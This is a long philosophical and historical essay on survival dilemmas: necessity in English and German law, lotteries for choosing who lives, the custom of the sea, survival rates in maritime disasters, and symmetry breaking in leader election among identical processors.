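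Dudley and Stephens's six-month sentence probably couldn't deter anyone in their position, since a starving man who believes he will die within days won't prefer death to half a year in a cell. Even so, Kant's exemption doesn't clearly cover them. The man in Kant's example faces certain drowning, whereas a ship might have found their boat the next day, as Coleridge pointed out.

### Necessity in German law

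Coleridge wrote that the killing was murder unless it could be "justified by some well-recognised excuse", which treats justification and excuse as the same thing. The German Criminal Code distinguishes them. Under section 34, a person who averts an immediate danger does nothing unlawful if there is no other way to avert it, the interest he protects substantially outweighs the one he harms, and his act is an appropriate means. Under section 35, a person's act is still unlawful, but he acts without guilt and the court doesn't punish him, if he acts to save himself, a relative or someone close to him from an immediate danger to life, limb or liberty that he can't otherwise avert.

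A hiker who breaks into a cabin in a blizzard is a simple case of justification. His life substantially outweighs a broken door, so the owner has to let him in, though the German Civil Code entitles the owner to compensation. Kant, as Ripstein reads him, would only excuse the hiker, because one person's need gives him no right to another person's property. Marshall objects that no human life could be that independent of other people's needs.

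Germany didn't always recognize a permission of this kind. The subtitle of Messner-Kreuzbauer (2024), *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition*, describes the change as going from an "alleged right" to an "absolutely ascertained principle of our law". But the principle doesn't cover the plank case, because German lawyers don't allow one life to outweigh another. *Excused Necessity in Western Legal Philosophy* (2015) likewise treats the plank as the classic case for an excuse. The man who pushes another off acts unlawfully, but section 35 protects him from punishment. Since German law allows self-defense against any unlawful attack, the man on the plank may fight back.

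Both fathers at the plank could rely on section 35 too, because it covers people who save their children. Someone in a nearby boat who drowned one child to save the other could rely on it only if he was personally close to the child he saved. The section also excludes people who can be expected to face the danger, such as those with a special legal duty to do so. This resembles Baldwin's rule for sailors, and it might have counted against Dudley as captain.

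German lawyers call people who share one danger, such as climbers on one rope or passengers in an overloaded boat, a *Gefahrengemeinschaft*, or community of danger. On the prevailing view, killing one member to save the rest is unlawful even if he would have died anyway, because the law may not weigh lives by their number or by how long they are likely to last. The killer may still be excused. Some lawyers would justify the killing when only one side has any chance of survival, as when a climber cuts the rope to a companion who is past saving. That exception does not cover the plank case, where either man could survive.

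In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers aboard, even if they seemed certain to die anyway. The judges left open how a criminal court should treat someone who still gave the order. Like Kant, they separated whether the state may authorize a killing from whether it must punish one.

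### What "never kill" costs

If everyone in danger follows the rule "never kill a harmless person", the rule creates no moral conflict between them, because all of them can obey it at once. In Kant's shipwreck, following it also causes no extra deaths, because one man is on the plank, the other is in the water, and a push only changes which of them drowns. But when everyone is already aboard and the boat or plank can't hold them all, more people die if they follow the rule than if they break it.

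Holmes's lawyers put the number of people in the longboat at 41. The crew killed 16, and the other 25 lived. Suppose that throwing people out was sure to save the rest, and that otherwise either everyone would have stayed afloat until morning or everyone would have drowned. Obeying the rule by throwing no one out would then have saved more people on average only if the boat had more than about a 61 percent chance of staying afloat, since 61 percent of 41 is 25. If the chance was 20 percent, about eight people would have survived on average, 17 fewer than the number who lived.

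Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody in the boat could know that chance. Cardozo, writing with Holmes in mind, denied that there is a rule of human jettison and asked who could tell when a rescuer's sails might come out of the fog. In Dudley's boat, waiting might have made the killing unnecessary, since Parker would probably have died first. These are good reasons to wait as long as possible, but waiting is also risky. The longboat had sixteen fewer people aboard when rescuers found it, so its survival doesn't show that it would have lasted the night with all 41.

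Coleridge's worry about who decides has stronger support in the two cases. The sailors of the William Brown killed only passengers, and Dudley and Stephens killed a half-conscious boy. People who are allowed to decide when killing is necessary tend to choose someone else to die. Holmes's prosecutors also argued that accepting his defense would put passengers on every ship at the mercy of the crew. A firm rule therefore protects people long before they are in a lifeboat, and counting the deaths from one night leaves out that benefit.

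Both objections count against letting the strong choose, but they are much weaker against a choice that everyone in the boat has agreed to and that puts everyone at equal risk. If 41 people know that they will all drown otherwise, and all accept the same risk of being one of the sixteen killed, no member of the crew is judging in his own favor. Anyone who would still forbid the killing has to hold that killing sixteen people is worse than letting 41 drown.

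Cardozo accepted that consequence. The distinction between killing people and letting them die is clear, and Moore and Hurd rely on it too in their case of the two infants. But it does little for the sixteen, who gain a few more hours at most if the boat sinks, while the other 25 lose the rest of their lives. The sixteen do keep the assurance that nobody will save himself by killing them. It is harder to say whether that assurance is worth 25 lives when the sixteen themselves would have agreed to the risk.

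## Should chance decide who survives?

People who are willing to share a risk equally need a method that gives each of them the same chance. The usual proposal is a public lottery, a random draw whose result everyone concerned can see and act on. Suppose that five people are in a boat that will certainly sink unless one of them leaves. If they refuse to choose anyone, all five will die. If they draw lots, each has a four-fifths chance of living. (The draw also breaks the symmetry between them, whether or not they care about fairness.)

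The British philosopher John Broome defends lotteries because he thinks people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Other writers argue from prior consent, saying that everyone has a reason to accept the draw beforehand because it replaces near-certain death with a known and much smaller risk. Both arguments support a draw in the boat of five, but they can lead to different answers when several people would have to die for one to survive.

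### Equal claims and equal chances

Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that Broome's theory of fairness begins with claims. A person has a claim to something if others owe it to her, perhaps because she needs it or because they are in her debt. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, which means treating equal claims equally.

If fairness were all that mattered, two swimmers with equal claims should let the plank drift away, since then neither would do better than the other. Ben Petura gave much the same answer about the two travellers in the desert. Broome avoids this conclusion because he thinks people have a separate duty to satisfy claims, which gives the swimmers a strong reason not to waste the plank.

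A draw is a compromise between these requirements. It gives the swimmers an equal chance, but only one gets the plank. By Broome's standard, it is less fair than letting both drown and fairer than handing the plank to one of them. Whether the unfairness is worth accepting depends on how much good the draw does. Piller describes children who can't agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win a draw. On Broome's theory, staying at home would be fairer, but that would be a poor reason for letting two people drown instead of one.

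The philosopher Tim Henning doubts that anyone has a duty to hold a lottery. He argues that a chance of getting something is no substitute for getting it. A swimmer who loses the draw drowns, just as he would if his rival had grabbed the plank without asking. Piller replies that Henning has misread Broome. On Piller's reading, equal chances matter to Broome because they are one way of treating people equally, so Broome's argument doesn't depend on a losing ticket being worth anything to the loser.

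Henning could still ask why equal treatment in the draw should matter to a man who is about to drown. Part of the answer is that a draw excludes bad reasons for choosing someone. In *The Equality of Lotteries*, Saunders prefers lotteries to auctions among people with equal claims because lotteries shut out unjust influences. On a sinking ship, an auction would give the last lifeboat seat to the richest passenger. A man who loses a fair draw is unlucky, but nobody has treated his life as less important.

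Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, agrees with Broome that giving people chances contributes to fairness, but holds that chances count only when the possible results are equally fair. Broome instead weighs the fairness of giving chances against the fairness of the result. Both views favor a draw between swimmers with equal claims, since the result is equally unfair whichever of them drowns. If one swimmer had a slightly stronger claim, Broome could still favor a draw, but Lazenby's view seems to imply that this swimmer should get the plank outright.

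### What everyone would accept in advance

The argument from prior consent doesn't need a theory of claims, because each of the five people in the boat only has to compare his own prospects with and without a draw. Notes on a class discussion at Pomona College apply the same reasoning to islanders who buy a boat together. The islanders would sensibly tell the captain to save the greatest number in an emergency, since none of them knows yet which group he will be in.

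If the five think the boat has more than an 80 percent chance of staying afloat with everyone aboard until help arrives, each of them is safer without a draw. They could also draw lots at once but agree that nobody has to leave until the water reaches a certain mark. They should choose the mark before the draw, because afterwards the loser will have a strong reason to say that the boat is safe.

A more serious difficulty is that some people may expect to do better without a draw. Suppose the four strongest passengers could easily throw out the weakest. A draw greatly benefits the weakest, but it exposes each of the others to a one-in-five risk of death that he could have avoided. The argument from prior consent gives the strong a reason to accept a draw only if a struggle would sink the boat more than one time in five, or if they have to decide before they know who will be strong. The best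 time to agree is therefore before the ship sails.

The argument also shows only what it would be sensible to accept. Passengers who never discussed a draw haven't promised to abide by one, and an infant can't promise anything.

### One person against five

Drawing lots is harder to defend when it could save one person and let several others die. Suppose six people are in the water beside a raft with five places. One of them has a broken back and has to lie across all five places, so either he or the other five can survive.

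John Taurek's article "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) made this kind of choice famous. In the version Lawlor discusses in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, a man called David needs all of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. In *Save the Five*, Barnett (2021) quotes Taurek's suggestion that a rescuer might toss a coin, because this would give all six an even chance and best express equal concern for each.

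Others would save the five outright. A third proposal is a weighted lottery, which gives each group a chance proportional to its size. The table applies all three methods to the raft. Its last column shows each person's chance of surviving if the six choose the method before knowing who will be injured.

| Method | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the injured man | Survivors on average | Each person's chance in advance |
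|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 50 percent |
| Weighted lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4.3 | 72 percent |
| Save the five | Certain to live | None | 5 | 83 percent |

The obvious objection to tossing a coin is that it saves two fewer people on average than going straight to the five. Going straight to the five avoids this loss but gives the injured man no chance, although he needs the raft as badly as anyone. The weighted lottery gives him a one-in-six chance, but if he wins, the other five die.

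Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that a rescuer should save the five without tossing one because the extra lives outweigh the unfairness. His view allows for a coin toss when the groups are nearly the same size, since tossing a coin between ten people and eleven saves, on average, only half a life fewer than saving the eleven. Lawlor similarly holds that numbers matter but that a coin toss may be right when they are close.

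Taurek might reply that a rescuer who saves the five still hasn't shown equal concern for the one. Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, thinks Taurek's coin flip rests on a principle of "equal greatest chance", under which people should have equal chances of survival and those chances should be as high as possible. The second condition explains why Taurek, unlike someone who cared only about equality, wouldn't let everyone die.

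Barnett's argument for saving the five begins with a case in which Taurek's concern for equal chances favors the larger group. A storm is about to strand six people, five on a big island and one on a small island, and nobody knows who will land where. A rescuer has to decide now where to send the only ship. Sending it to the big island gives each person a five-sixths chance of rescue, while sending it to the small island gives each a one-sixth chance. Barnett thinks that even someone who denies that numbers count should choose the big island.

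He then asks why the answer should change once the six have landed. Suppose a die settles their positions at midnight, but nobody sees the result until morning. If the roll itself makes the difference, a rescuer who decides at 11:59 must save the five, but one who decides two minutes later may toss a coin, though he knows nothing more. If learning who is where makes the difference, a defender of Taurek has to explain how much the rescuer must learn. It would be odd if the rescuer had to toss a coin once he learned that the person on the small island was second in alphabetical order.

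A reader of Barnett's essay replied that choosing a job raises a similar problem. Someone who knows only that two jobs exist has no reason to prefer either, so any small advantage would decide the choice. But someone who knows both jobs well may find that neither is better, even if one pays five dollars a week more. It is hard to say how much a person must learn about the jobs before this happens. Barnett answered that the comparison would limit Taurek's view to people the rescuer knows well, so the view wouldn't apply to aid for distant strangers.

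The injured man on the raft can reply more simply that he knows which of the six he is and never agreed to save the larger group. Barnett's argument shows that agreeing would once have been in his interest, not that he agreed. But if the six had discussed the matter on deck the day before, each would have had a good reason to prefer saving the five, as the last column of the table shows.

### Timmermann's individualist lottery

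In *The individualist lottery* (2004), the philosopher Jens Timmermann proposed a way to favor larger groups without counting them. In his main example, which Barnett quotes, A is alone on one island, B and C are together on another, and a ship can reach only one island.

The rescuer spins a wheel with three equal sectors, each bearing one person's name. If it stops at A, the rescuer saves A, and B and C die. If it stops at B, the rescuer goes to B's island and, once there, has a duty to save C too. If it stops at C, he also saves both. All three have the same one-third chance of winning, but B and C each have a two-thirds chance of living because each is also saved if the other wins.

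For the raft, the wheel has six sectors. The injured man wins one time in six and the five survive five times in six, as in the weighted lottery. But Timmermann reaches these odds without giving any weight to groups. He draws for one person and then saves anyone else who can come along without taking that person's place.

His critics doubt that the difference is enough. Huseby (2011), in *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?*, argues that the wheel is plausible only if its appeal comes partly from saving more lives, and that people who reject that kind of reasoning should toss a coin if they use chance at all. The injured man could also object on his own behalf that he is far less likely than the others to survive, even though he has an equal chance of winning the spin.

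Weighted lotteries in general face a similar charge. Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, argues that they fail to treat each person with equal respect, although many people are drawn to them out of concern for individuals. Saunders, in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, defends them on grounds of fairness and Pareto-optimality, the principle of not passing up a change that helps someone and harms nobody. That principle doesn't settle how the rescuer should choose an island, but it supports Timmermann's second step, since saving C as well as B leaves A no worse off once the ship is at B and C's island.

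Timmermann's method becomes more complicated when a person belongs to several groups that could survive together, as is normal in a lifeboat. In the boat of five, any four can stay, so the passengers can draw names until they have filled four places. Each has a four-fifths chance of staying, the same as if they had drawn one name to leave.

*Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, 2024) examines a case devised by Gerard Vong in which drawing names to decide whom to save seems to go badly wrong. A thousand people are in danger, and a rescuer can save the first 500, the last 500, or any two people. He draws one name and then a second. If both belong to the same half, he can save that entire half; otherwise, he can save only those two. The names are slightly more likely to come from different halves, with a probability of 50.05 percent.

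Vong calls this outcome "deeply implausible". His own lottery divides each person's share of the chances among the groups that include that person, and adjusts the division according to who else is in them. It has about a 67 percent chance of saving 500. But when Tank and colleagues change the case so that the rescuer can save any three people instead of any two, that chance drops to about 25 percent.

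Tank and colleagues also show that the problem arises even when groups don't overlap. Suppose 500 people form one group and another thousand form 500 separate pairs. Any lottery that gives each person equal influence has a two-thirds chance of saving only a pair, because two-thirds of the people are in pairs. They therefore reject a minimum standard for lotteries and would compare them by the average number of people they save, as a share of the most that could be saved. In Vong's original case, Timmermann's lottery scores about 0.50 and Vong's scores 0.67. With groups of three, the scores are 0.2538 and 0.2541.

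This defends Timmermann against Vong, but it will do little to reassure someone who thinks numbers should count. A rescuer who could have saved 500 people but saves only two or three may reasonably wonder whether he should have held a lottery at all.

### First come, age, social value and need

People in danger are rarely alike in every respect, so critics of lotteries often argue that some difference between them should decide who survives. Each common proposal depends on facts that people in the water may dispute.

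"First come, first served" is fast and needs no equipment. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes treated first possession as a natural form of lottery and also recommended lots for things that people can neither divide nor share. But who arrives first may depend on more than luck. On a sinking ship, passengers with cabins near the deck will usually reach the planks before those who sleep below. Saunders cites possible bias as a reason to prefer an artificial draw to a natural one. The rule also doesn't help two swimmers who disagree about who was first.

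Age is easier to check, at least on land. One argument for saving the younger person is that the older one has already had a "fair innings". Healthcare Economist (2025) quotes a precise version from the economist Matthew Adler and colleagues: if two otherwise identical policies give the same gain in expected lifetime well-being, the one that gives it to a younger person is better. This version gives less weight to further gains for people who have already had more, and it doesn't depend on the young having more years left. For example, if the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, ten more years would add about 1.0 at the age of 20 and 0.6 at the age of 70.

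Piller points out that the importance of age depends on what people have a claim to. A young swimmer has a stronger claim than an old one if the claim is to a reasonably long life, but their claims may be equal if it is to rescue from drowning. *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources* (2025) reports a survey of 301 people, conducted between 2020 and 2022, in which 63 percent gave priority to younger patients, 20 percent favored older ones, and 17 percent preferred equal chances. The study presents these results as support for lotteries weighted by the strength of people's claims. Two swimmers who already share a rule about age can apply it without settling this debate, if they are honest and differ in age.

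Social value is much harder to judge. A source sheet on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, quotes two opposing views of how to choose among patients. Rabbi Walter Wurzburger held that doctors can't escape responsibility by choosing at random and should devise a rational system of priorities. The theologian Paul Ramsey thought that when not all lives can be saved, people should stand aside from the choice as far as possible. Wurzburger's advice suits a hospital better than it suits swimmers competing for a plank, because a hospital committee can write its rules before it meets the patients and exclude anyone with a personal interest. Each swimmer would be judging his own worth against his rival's.

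Need is a better criterion if one swimmer needs the plank more than the other. Suppose one has a 40 percent chance of reaching shore without it and the other has only 10 percent. Giving the plank to the weaker swimmer would help the needier person and also save more lives, 1.4 on average compared with 1.1 if the stronger one takes it. But each swimmer may honestly believe he is the weaker one, and neither has time to prove it.

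Broome thinks it implausible that a person who is only very slightly less needy than another should have no chance at all, and his theory suggests a weighted lottery. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that if I need a medicine to save my finger and you need it to save your life, I shouldn't have even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it. Piller agrees that you should get the medicine, but argues that Broome's theory doesn't imply otherwise, because when claims are very unequal, the risk of satisfying the much weaker one makes a lottery less fair than satisfying the stronger one directly.

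A draw can be useful even to people who accept one of these criteria. Two swimmers who both want to save the neediest, but can't agree who that is, could toss a coin without giving up their principle. They would still have to agree on some facts, such as whether the plank can't hold both and whether the toss was fair, but those are usually easier to establish than which of them should be saved.

### Must the loser comply?

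Someone who agrees to a fair draw may change his mind if he loses. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that no one can give up the right to resist death, and that a promise not to defend oneself against force is void because people will always choose the danger of fighting over the certainty of dying. As evidence, he noted that governments lead condemned men to execution under armed guard, which would be unnecessary if anyone expected them to keep such a promise.

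If Hobbes is right, the loser in the boat of five has a naked liberty to fight for his place, and the other four have the same liberty to throw him out. A draw may still be worth holding. Suppose that half of all losers fight and every fight sinks the boat. Each passenger then has a 40 percent chance of surviving, which is half the chance they would have if no loser fought but still far better than certain death.

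People who think a fair draw is binding can appeal to fair play. The loser had a four-fifths chance of survival only because the others accepted the same risk, and if he had won, he would have expected one of them to leave. He can't reasonably demand another draw either, because the next loser could do the same, and if every loser did, the boat would sink with all five aboard. Lazenby's view offers some support for this. He thinks a chance partly satisfies a person's claim even if the person loses, so someone who has already had a chance has a weaker case for another than someone who hasn't had one.

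Hobbes could accept that a man must honor a lost bet but deny that he must honor an agreement to die if he loses a draw. Keeping such an agreement is a lot to ask, but soldiers and firefighters sometimes accept orders that will probably kill them, and people don't generally think their promises lapse when the danger arrives. Fear of death may excuse a loser who fights to stay in the boat, even if he had a duty to leave. His duty is less clear if he never agreed to the draw, or agreed only because the others threatened him.

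Even a binding promise doesn't automatically give others the right to enforce it by killing. If a man promises his sister a kidney and backs out on the morning of the operation, he may have wronged her badly, but the surgeon has no right to take the kidney by force. Someone could argue that, in the same way, the loser of the draw in a lifeboat ought to step over the side, but nobody may push him. The problem doesn't arise with Cicero's wise man, who yields as if he had lost a draw, because he goes willingly.

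The comparison isn't exact, because the man who keeps his kidney only withholds help, while the loser who keeps his seat is helping to sink the boat. The five would also have had good reason to agree to enforcement in advance. Before the draw, each has an 80 percent chance of living, instead of 40 percent, if the loser will leave or the others can remove him without a struggle that sinks the boat. Their consent makes a strong moral case for removing him, though on Coleridge's reasoning it probably wouldn't protect them in court.

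Force is less of a problem at the plank if the swimmers draw lots before either has taken hold of it. The loser then has to stay off, and the winner has to keep him off only if the loser breaks his word. On Moore and Hurd's distinction, keeping him off would be letting him drown rather than killing him. Passengers who have time to choose should therefore draw for places before anyone gets into the boat, so that the losers don't have to be thrown out.

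## Have shared rules held in real shipwrecks?

Two famous rules applied in shipwrecks, and the records suggest that people often broke both. Under the custom of the sea, which covered food rather than places in a boat, starving survivors first ate anyone who had already died. If no bodies were left, they drew lots to decide whom to kill, and everyone was supposed to run the same risk. Sailors knew this before they left port, so they didn't have to invent a method in an open boat. Under the other rule, "women and children first", people also knew in advance who should give way.

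### The custom of the sea

Campàs Velasco (2025), in *Navigating maritime law, law of the sea and human rights protection*, stresses that the custom allowed survivors to kill one of their group only if they cast lots, because doing so treated every life as equal.

The crew of the Essex, an American whaleship that a whale sank in the Pacific in 1820, seem to have kept to a shared rule of drawing lots. According to Psychopomp's magazine essay *The Custom of the Sea*, the men in one of the ship's boats put pieces of paper in a hat, and a sailor called Coffin drew the losing lot. They drew again to decide who would kill him. Ramsdell lost that draw and refused at first, but eventually gave in. Coffin asked the captain to take a message to his mother, then died without a struggle, much as Cicero's wise man would have.

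ExplorersWeb's *How Cannibalism on the High Seas Became Illegal* reports that two weeks after the Francis Spaight was wrecked in 1835, Captain Gorman ordered a draw among the four cabin boys only. Patrick O'Brien, fourteen, protested that he had agreed to a draw among the whole crew. The captain went ahead, and O'Brien drew the short straw. He tried to defend himself with a small knife, but the captain and several of the men overpowered him and cut his throat.

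In a crew of sixteen, say, a fair draw would have given each boy a one-in-sixteen chance of dying. A draw among the four boys raised this to one in four and put the men in no danger. Campàs Velasco points out that boys on the Francis Spaight were supporting widowed mothers, which counts against defending the arrangement on the ground that the men had families to feed. She also argues that any consent sailors gave to the custom depended on an equal chance of survival, so it couldn't cover a draw among only the boys. O'Brien made the same objection before he died.

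Nobody went to prison for killing him. ExplorersWeb says the courts acquitted the captain and crew, while Campàs Velasco says no charges followed. Newspaper reports of the time were sympathetic to the men and mentioned only that they had drawn lots, so anyone relying on them would count the Francis Spaight as a case in which sailors kept their rule.

A draw can also exclude someone for a better reason. When several sailors from the whaleship Janet were adrift in a boat, they exempted the captain from the draw, probably because only he could navigate, though accounts of the case conflict. Everyone aboard might have agreed to that exemption beforehand, since losing the navigator could kill them all. It's much harder to think of a reason why a crew of sixteen should agree to exempt twelve of its members.

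ExplorersWeb goes further and claims that the real custom was to eat cabin boys, passengers and members of racial minorities, then pretend there had been a draw. Campàs Velasco, citing the legal scholar Itamar Mann and the historian Amy Mitchell-Cook, also says that members of racial and ethnic minorities were often among the "unlucky" ones. A single such result doesn't show that a draw was rigged, because a fair draw can pick anybody, but a series of them would be stronger evidence. If boys made up a quarter of each of five starving crews, fair draws would choose a boy all five times only about once in a thousand. But historians don't have a complete list of draws to test, and only survivors could describe a draw afterwards.

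*Cannibalism and the Common Law*, by the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson, is a history of the Mignonette, the yacht from which Dudley and Stephens escaped. According to the bookseller Wildy's description of the book, killing and cannibalism after a shipwreck were an accepted custom among Victorian seamen, and the public strongly sympathized with the two men. They had killed Parker without drawing lots, so people on land may have cared less about the lottery than the custom required.

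### Women and children first

"Women and children first" is simpler to follow than a lottery because everyone can see whom it favors. A man and a woman who both accept it have no conflict over the last seat in a lifeboat. The rule doesn't determine which men should get the seats that no woman or child needs, or which women should get seats when there aren't enough even for them.

*Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (2012), by the Swedish economists Elinder and Erixson, uses data on more than 15,000 people to examine how women fared in 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011. They started with an almanac's list of notable shipwrecks and chose peacetime disasters to passenger ships that carried at least 100 people and whose passenger and crew lists showed how many of each sex had survived. They also included one wartime disaster, the sinking of the Lusitania by a German submarine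 in 1915, because other researchers had already studied it.

"Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters" (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers 18 shipwrecks and bases most of its results on the 16 other than the Titanic and the Lusitania. It estimates the effect of sex on survival by comparing people aboard the same ship, because otherwise a mild accident on a ship with many women would make women look better at surviving shipwrecks. Women's chance of survival was 16.7 percentage points lower than men's, and the crew's was 18.7 points higher than the passengers'. When all 18 ships are considered separately, women did clearly worse than men on 11 and clearly better on only two, the Titanic and the British troopship Birkenhead.

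Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Every man for himself*, an earlier version of the study, also give the simple survival rates, before any adjustment for differences between ships:

| Group | Survived, 16 ships | Survived, Titanic |
|---|---|---|
| Crew, including captains | 61 percent | 24 percent |
| Captains | 44 percent (7 of 16) | The captain died |
| Male passengers | 37 percent | 17 percent |
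| Female passengers | 27 percent | 75 percent |
| Children (9 of the 16 ships) | 15 percent | 51 percent |

The published paper reports that women survived at about half the rate of men, 17.9 percent against 34.6 percent. This probably overstates the relative difference, because the 34.6 percent is the starting value in a calculation that gives each ship its own level of danger, not an average for men on all 16 ships. It matches the figures for the Birkenhead alone. Among passengers in the table, women survived at about seven-tenths of the men's rate. The gap of 16.7 percentage points doesn't depend on the starting value.

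Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in these disasters. They accept that a small survival disadvantage for women would be hard to interpret, since men's help might have reduced a larger one. But they take a large disadvantage as evidence that men rarely followed the rule of "women and children first."

That conclusion is too confident, because many people on these ships died without anyone having a chance to give way to them. The Russian cruise ship Bulgaria sank in two to eight minutes in 2011, when most of the children aboard were in the music room, many without their parents. Only 31 percent of the children survived, but even men who fully accepted "women and children first" might not have been able to reach them. On the ferry Estonia, which sank in the Baltic in 1994, 22 percent of the men survived but only 5 percent of the women.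 The gap by age was similar, at 20 percent of people between 16 and 50 and 4 percent of those over 50. Strength and speed probably explain much of both gaps. Where people slept also mattered, and first-class passengers generally survived more often than those on the lower decks.

The crew's survival advantage also has more than one possible explanation. Sailors know the ship and usually hear of the danger early, and a lifeboat needs some of them to row and steer it, as Justice Baldwin acknowledged in the Holmes case. We can't tell from survival rates alone whether a sailor took a passenger's seat or was needed in the boat by the passengers.

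The sample also probably includes too many British and American ships, because passenger lists are hard to find for many poorer countries. Elinder and Erixson had to leave out the Doña Paz, a Philippine ship whose sinking killed more than 4,000 people by some estimates. They also had to guess most passengers' sex from their names. On the American liner Arctic, they left out 78 people listed only by an initial, 77 of whom had died.

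### The Titanic and the Lusitania

The Titanic made "women and children first" famous, but the rule seems to have failed on the Lusitania three years later, though the two ships were similar in other ways. Kluger's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, a press account of research on the disasters, gives death rates of 69 percent for the Titanic and 67 percent for the Lusitania. Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* reports that both captains ordered their crews to put women and children in the boats first.

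Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, attributed the difference between the Titanic, which sank in two hours and 40 minutes, and the Lusitania, which sank in 18 minutes, to the time available. They argued that fear makes people flee at first, and that social rules regain their influence only once the surge of adrenaline has passed.

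Researchers compared each group of passengers with third-class passengers aged 35 or over who were travelling without children, whom they expected to have the lowest chance of survival. On the Titanic, women between 16 and 35 were 48 percentage points more likely to survive than this group, and men of the same age were 6.5 points less likely. On the Lusitania, the women's advantage fell to 10 points, while the men were 8 points more likely to survive than the comparison group. Children under 16 had a 31-point advantage on the Titanic and none on the Lusitania.

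Press reports made such differences look smaller than they were by giving them as percentages. A report quoted in Old Salt Blog's *Women and Children First* says that women on the Titanic were 53 percent more likely to survive than men. The figure must mean 53 percentage points, because by Elinder and Erixson's count female passengers were more than four times as likely to survive as male passengers.

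The survival rates fit the explanation from time, but two ships can't establish it, because they differed in other ways that could have had the same effect. Kluger mentions that the Lusitania's passengers were travelling in wartime, that a torpedo is more alarming than a scrape against an iceberg, and that everyone aboard knew what had happened to the Titanic. The Lusitania also leaned so far to one side that the crew couldn't launch all the lifeboats. An order to give women the first seats does little good if the boats never reach the water. (Nor does the Titanic count twice as evidence. In *Correction for "Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms"*, the three authors apologized for not citing an earlier paper of their own that contained much of the same data and results.)

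Elinder and Erixson tested the explanation on their 16 other ships and found that women did about equally badly relative to men whether a ship sank quickly or slowly. The earlier version of their study also included the Titanic, and there women appeared to do 8 points worse on ships that sank quickly. After they accounted for the captain's orders and other differences, the gap fell to 3.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. So the evidence that time matters comes mostly from the Titanic.

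### Orders and enforcement

Elinder and Erixson found evidence that captains had ordered "women and children first" on five of the 18 ships. The last column of the table compares the survival rates of all women and all men aboard, including the crew.

| Ship | Time to sink | Women's survival rate compared with men's |
|---|---|---|
| Birkenhead, 1852 | About 20 minutes | 67 points higher |
| Arctic, 1854 | Several hours | 20 points lower |
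| Northfleet, 1873 | About 30 minutes | 23 points lower |
| Titanic, 1912 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 53 points higher |
| Lusitania, 1915 | 18 minutes | 3 points lower, which could be chance |

What happened on the first two ships was almost the reverse of what Frey and colleagues would predict. The Birkenhead hit a rock off South Africa with several hundred soldiers aboard and only three usable lifeboats. Lieutenant-Colonel Seton ordered his men to stand fast while the women and children boarded, and one survivor said Seton drew his sword to keep the way clear. All the women and children survived, but only about a third of the men did. Following the rule required unusually little sacrifice, since it protected only about twenty people. If soldiers had taken all twenty places, most of the soldiers would still have had no place in a boat.

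The Arctic stayed afloat for hours after colliding with another ship off Newfoundland, so its crew had time to recover from the first shock. Captain Luce ordered women and children into the boats and threatened violence against anyone who disobeyed, but he hesitated to carry out the threat. Crew members filled the boats instead, and every woman aboard died.

These two cases suggest that a known rule and a clear order may have little effect unless someone will enforce them. On the Titanic, officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. Elinder and Erixson compare this to experiments in which selfish players share with others only because a third person can punish them. On this view, many men on the Titanic may have stood back because they feared the officers, not because they believed in the rule. We can't tell which from the lists of survivors, because a man who stepped aside and drowned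 appears the same in them whether he acted from chivalry or fear.

The statistical evidence for the effect of orders is weaker than the stories. Elinder and Erixson estimated that, among the 16 ships, the captain's order improved women's chances of survival relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points after adjusting for other differences. Without those adjustments, the estimate was only 1.9 points, which could be chance. Only three of the ships had such an order, and the data for one of them, the Birkenhead, include just seven women. In the earlier version of the study, adding the Titanic raised the estimate from 7 points to 31. Captains may also have given the order mainly when they thought the crew would obey it.

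Passengers also have to trust whoever enforces the rule. Elinder and Erixson point out that a captain who orders "women and children first" agrees to stay aboard until they have left, so the order puts his own life at risk. The Titanic's captain, the Birkenhead's commander and Seton all died. Captain Gorman had the same kind of authority on the Francis Spaight, but he used it to keep himself out of the draw and then to help overpower the boy who lost.

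## What happens when the people in danger all reason identically?

Two swimmers alone at a plank have no captain to order one of them off. Suppose they follow the same rule, know the same things and reason in the same way. Neither can then work out that he is the one who should let go, because any reason he finds for letting go applies equally to the other. Further reasoning doesn't help, because if one foresees that both will let go and decides to hold on, the other does the same.

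Real swimmers are never exactly alike, since one may be colder, older or nearer the wreck than another. Computers can start in identical states, and computer scientists have proved exact results about what happens when they do.

### Identical processors in a ring

Computer scientists call their version of the problem leader election. Processors in a network must choose exactly one of themselves as leader, just as the swimmers must choose exactly one of themselves to keep the plank. In the standard case, the processors form a ring, run the same program and have no names or serial numbers. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no program can reliably choose a leader in such a ring without using chance.

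Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, explain her argument with a ring of four processors. Each processor starts in the same state as the one opposite. At each step, the two receive the same message, change in the same way and send the same message on, so they always remain in the same state. If one declares itself the leader, the other does too, so the ring either gets two leaders or never finishes. The textbook chapter *Leader election* extends this step-by-step proof to any network with the same kind of symmetry, where matching processors would all declare themselves the leader at the same time.

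The processors exchange messages throughout, so communication alone isn't enough to make them act differently. Two identical swimmers who talk it over will both offer to give way at the same moment, and then both refuse the other's offer.

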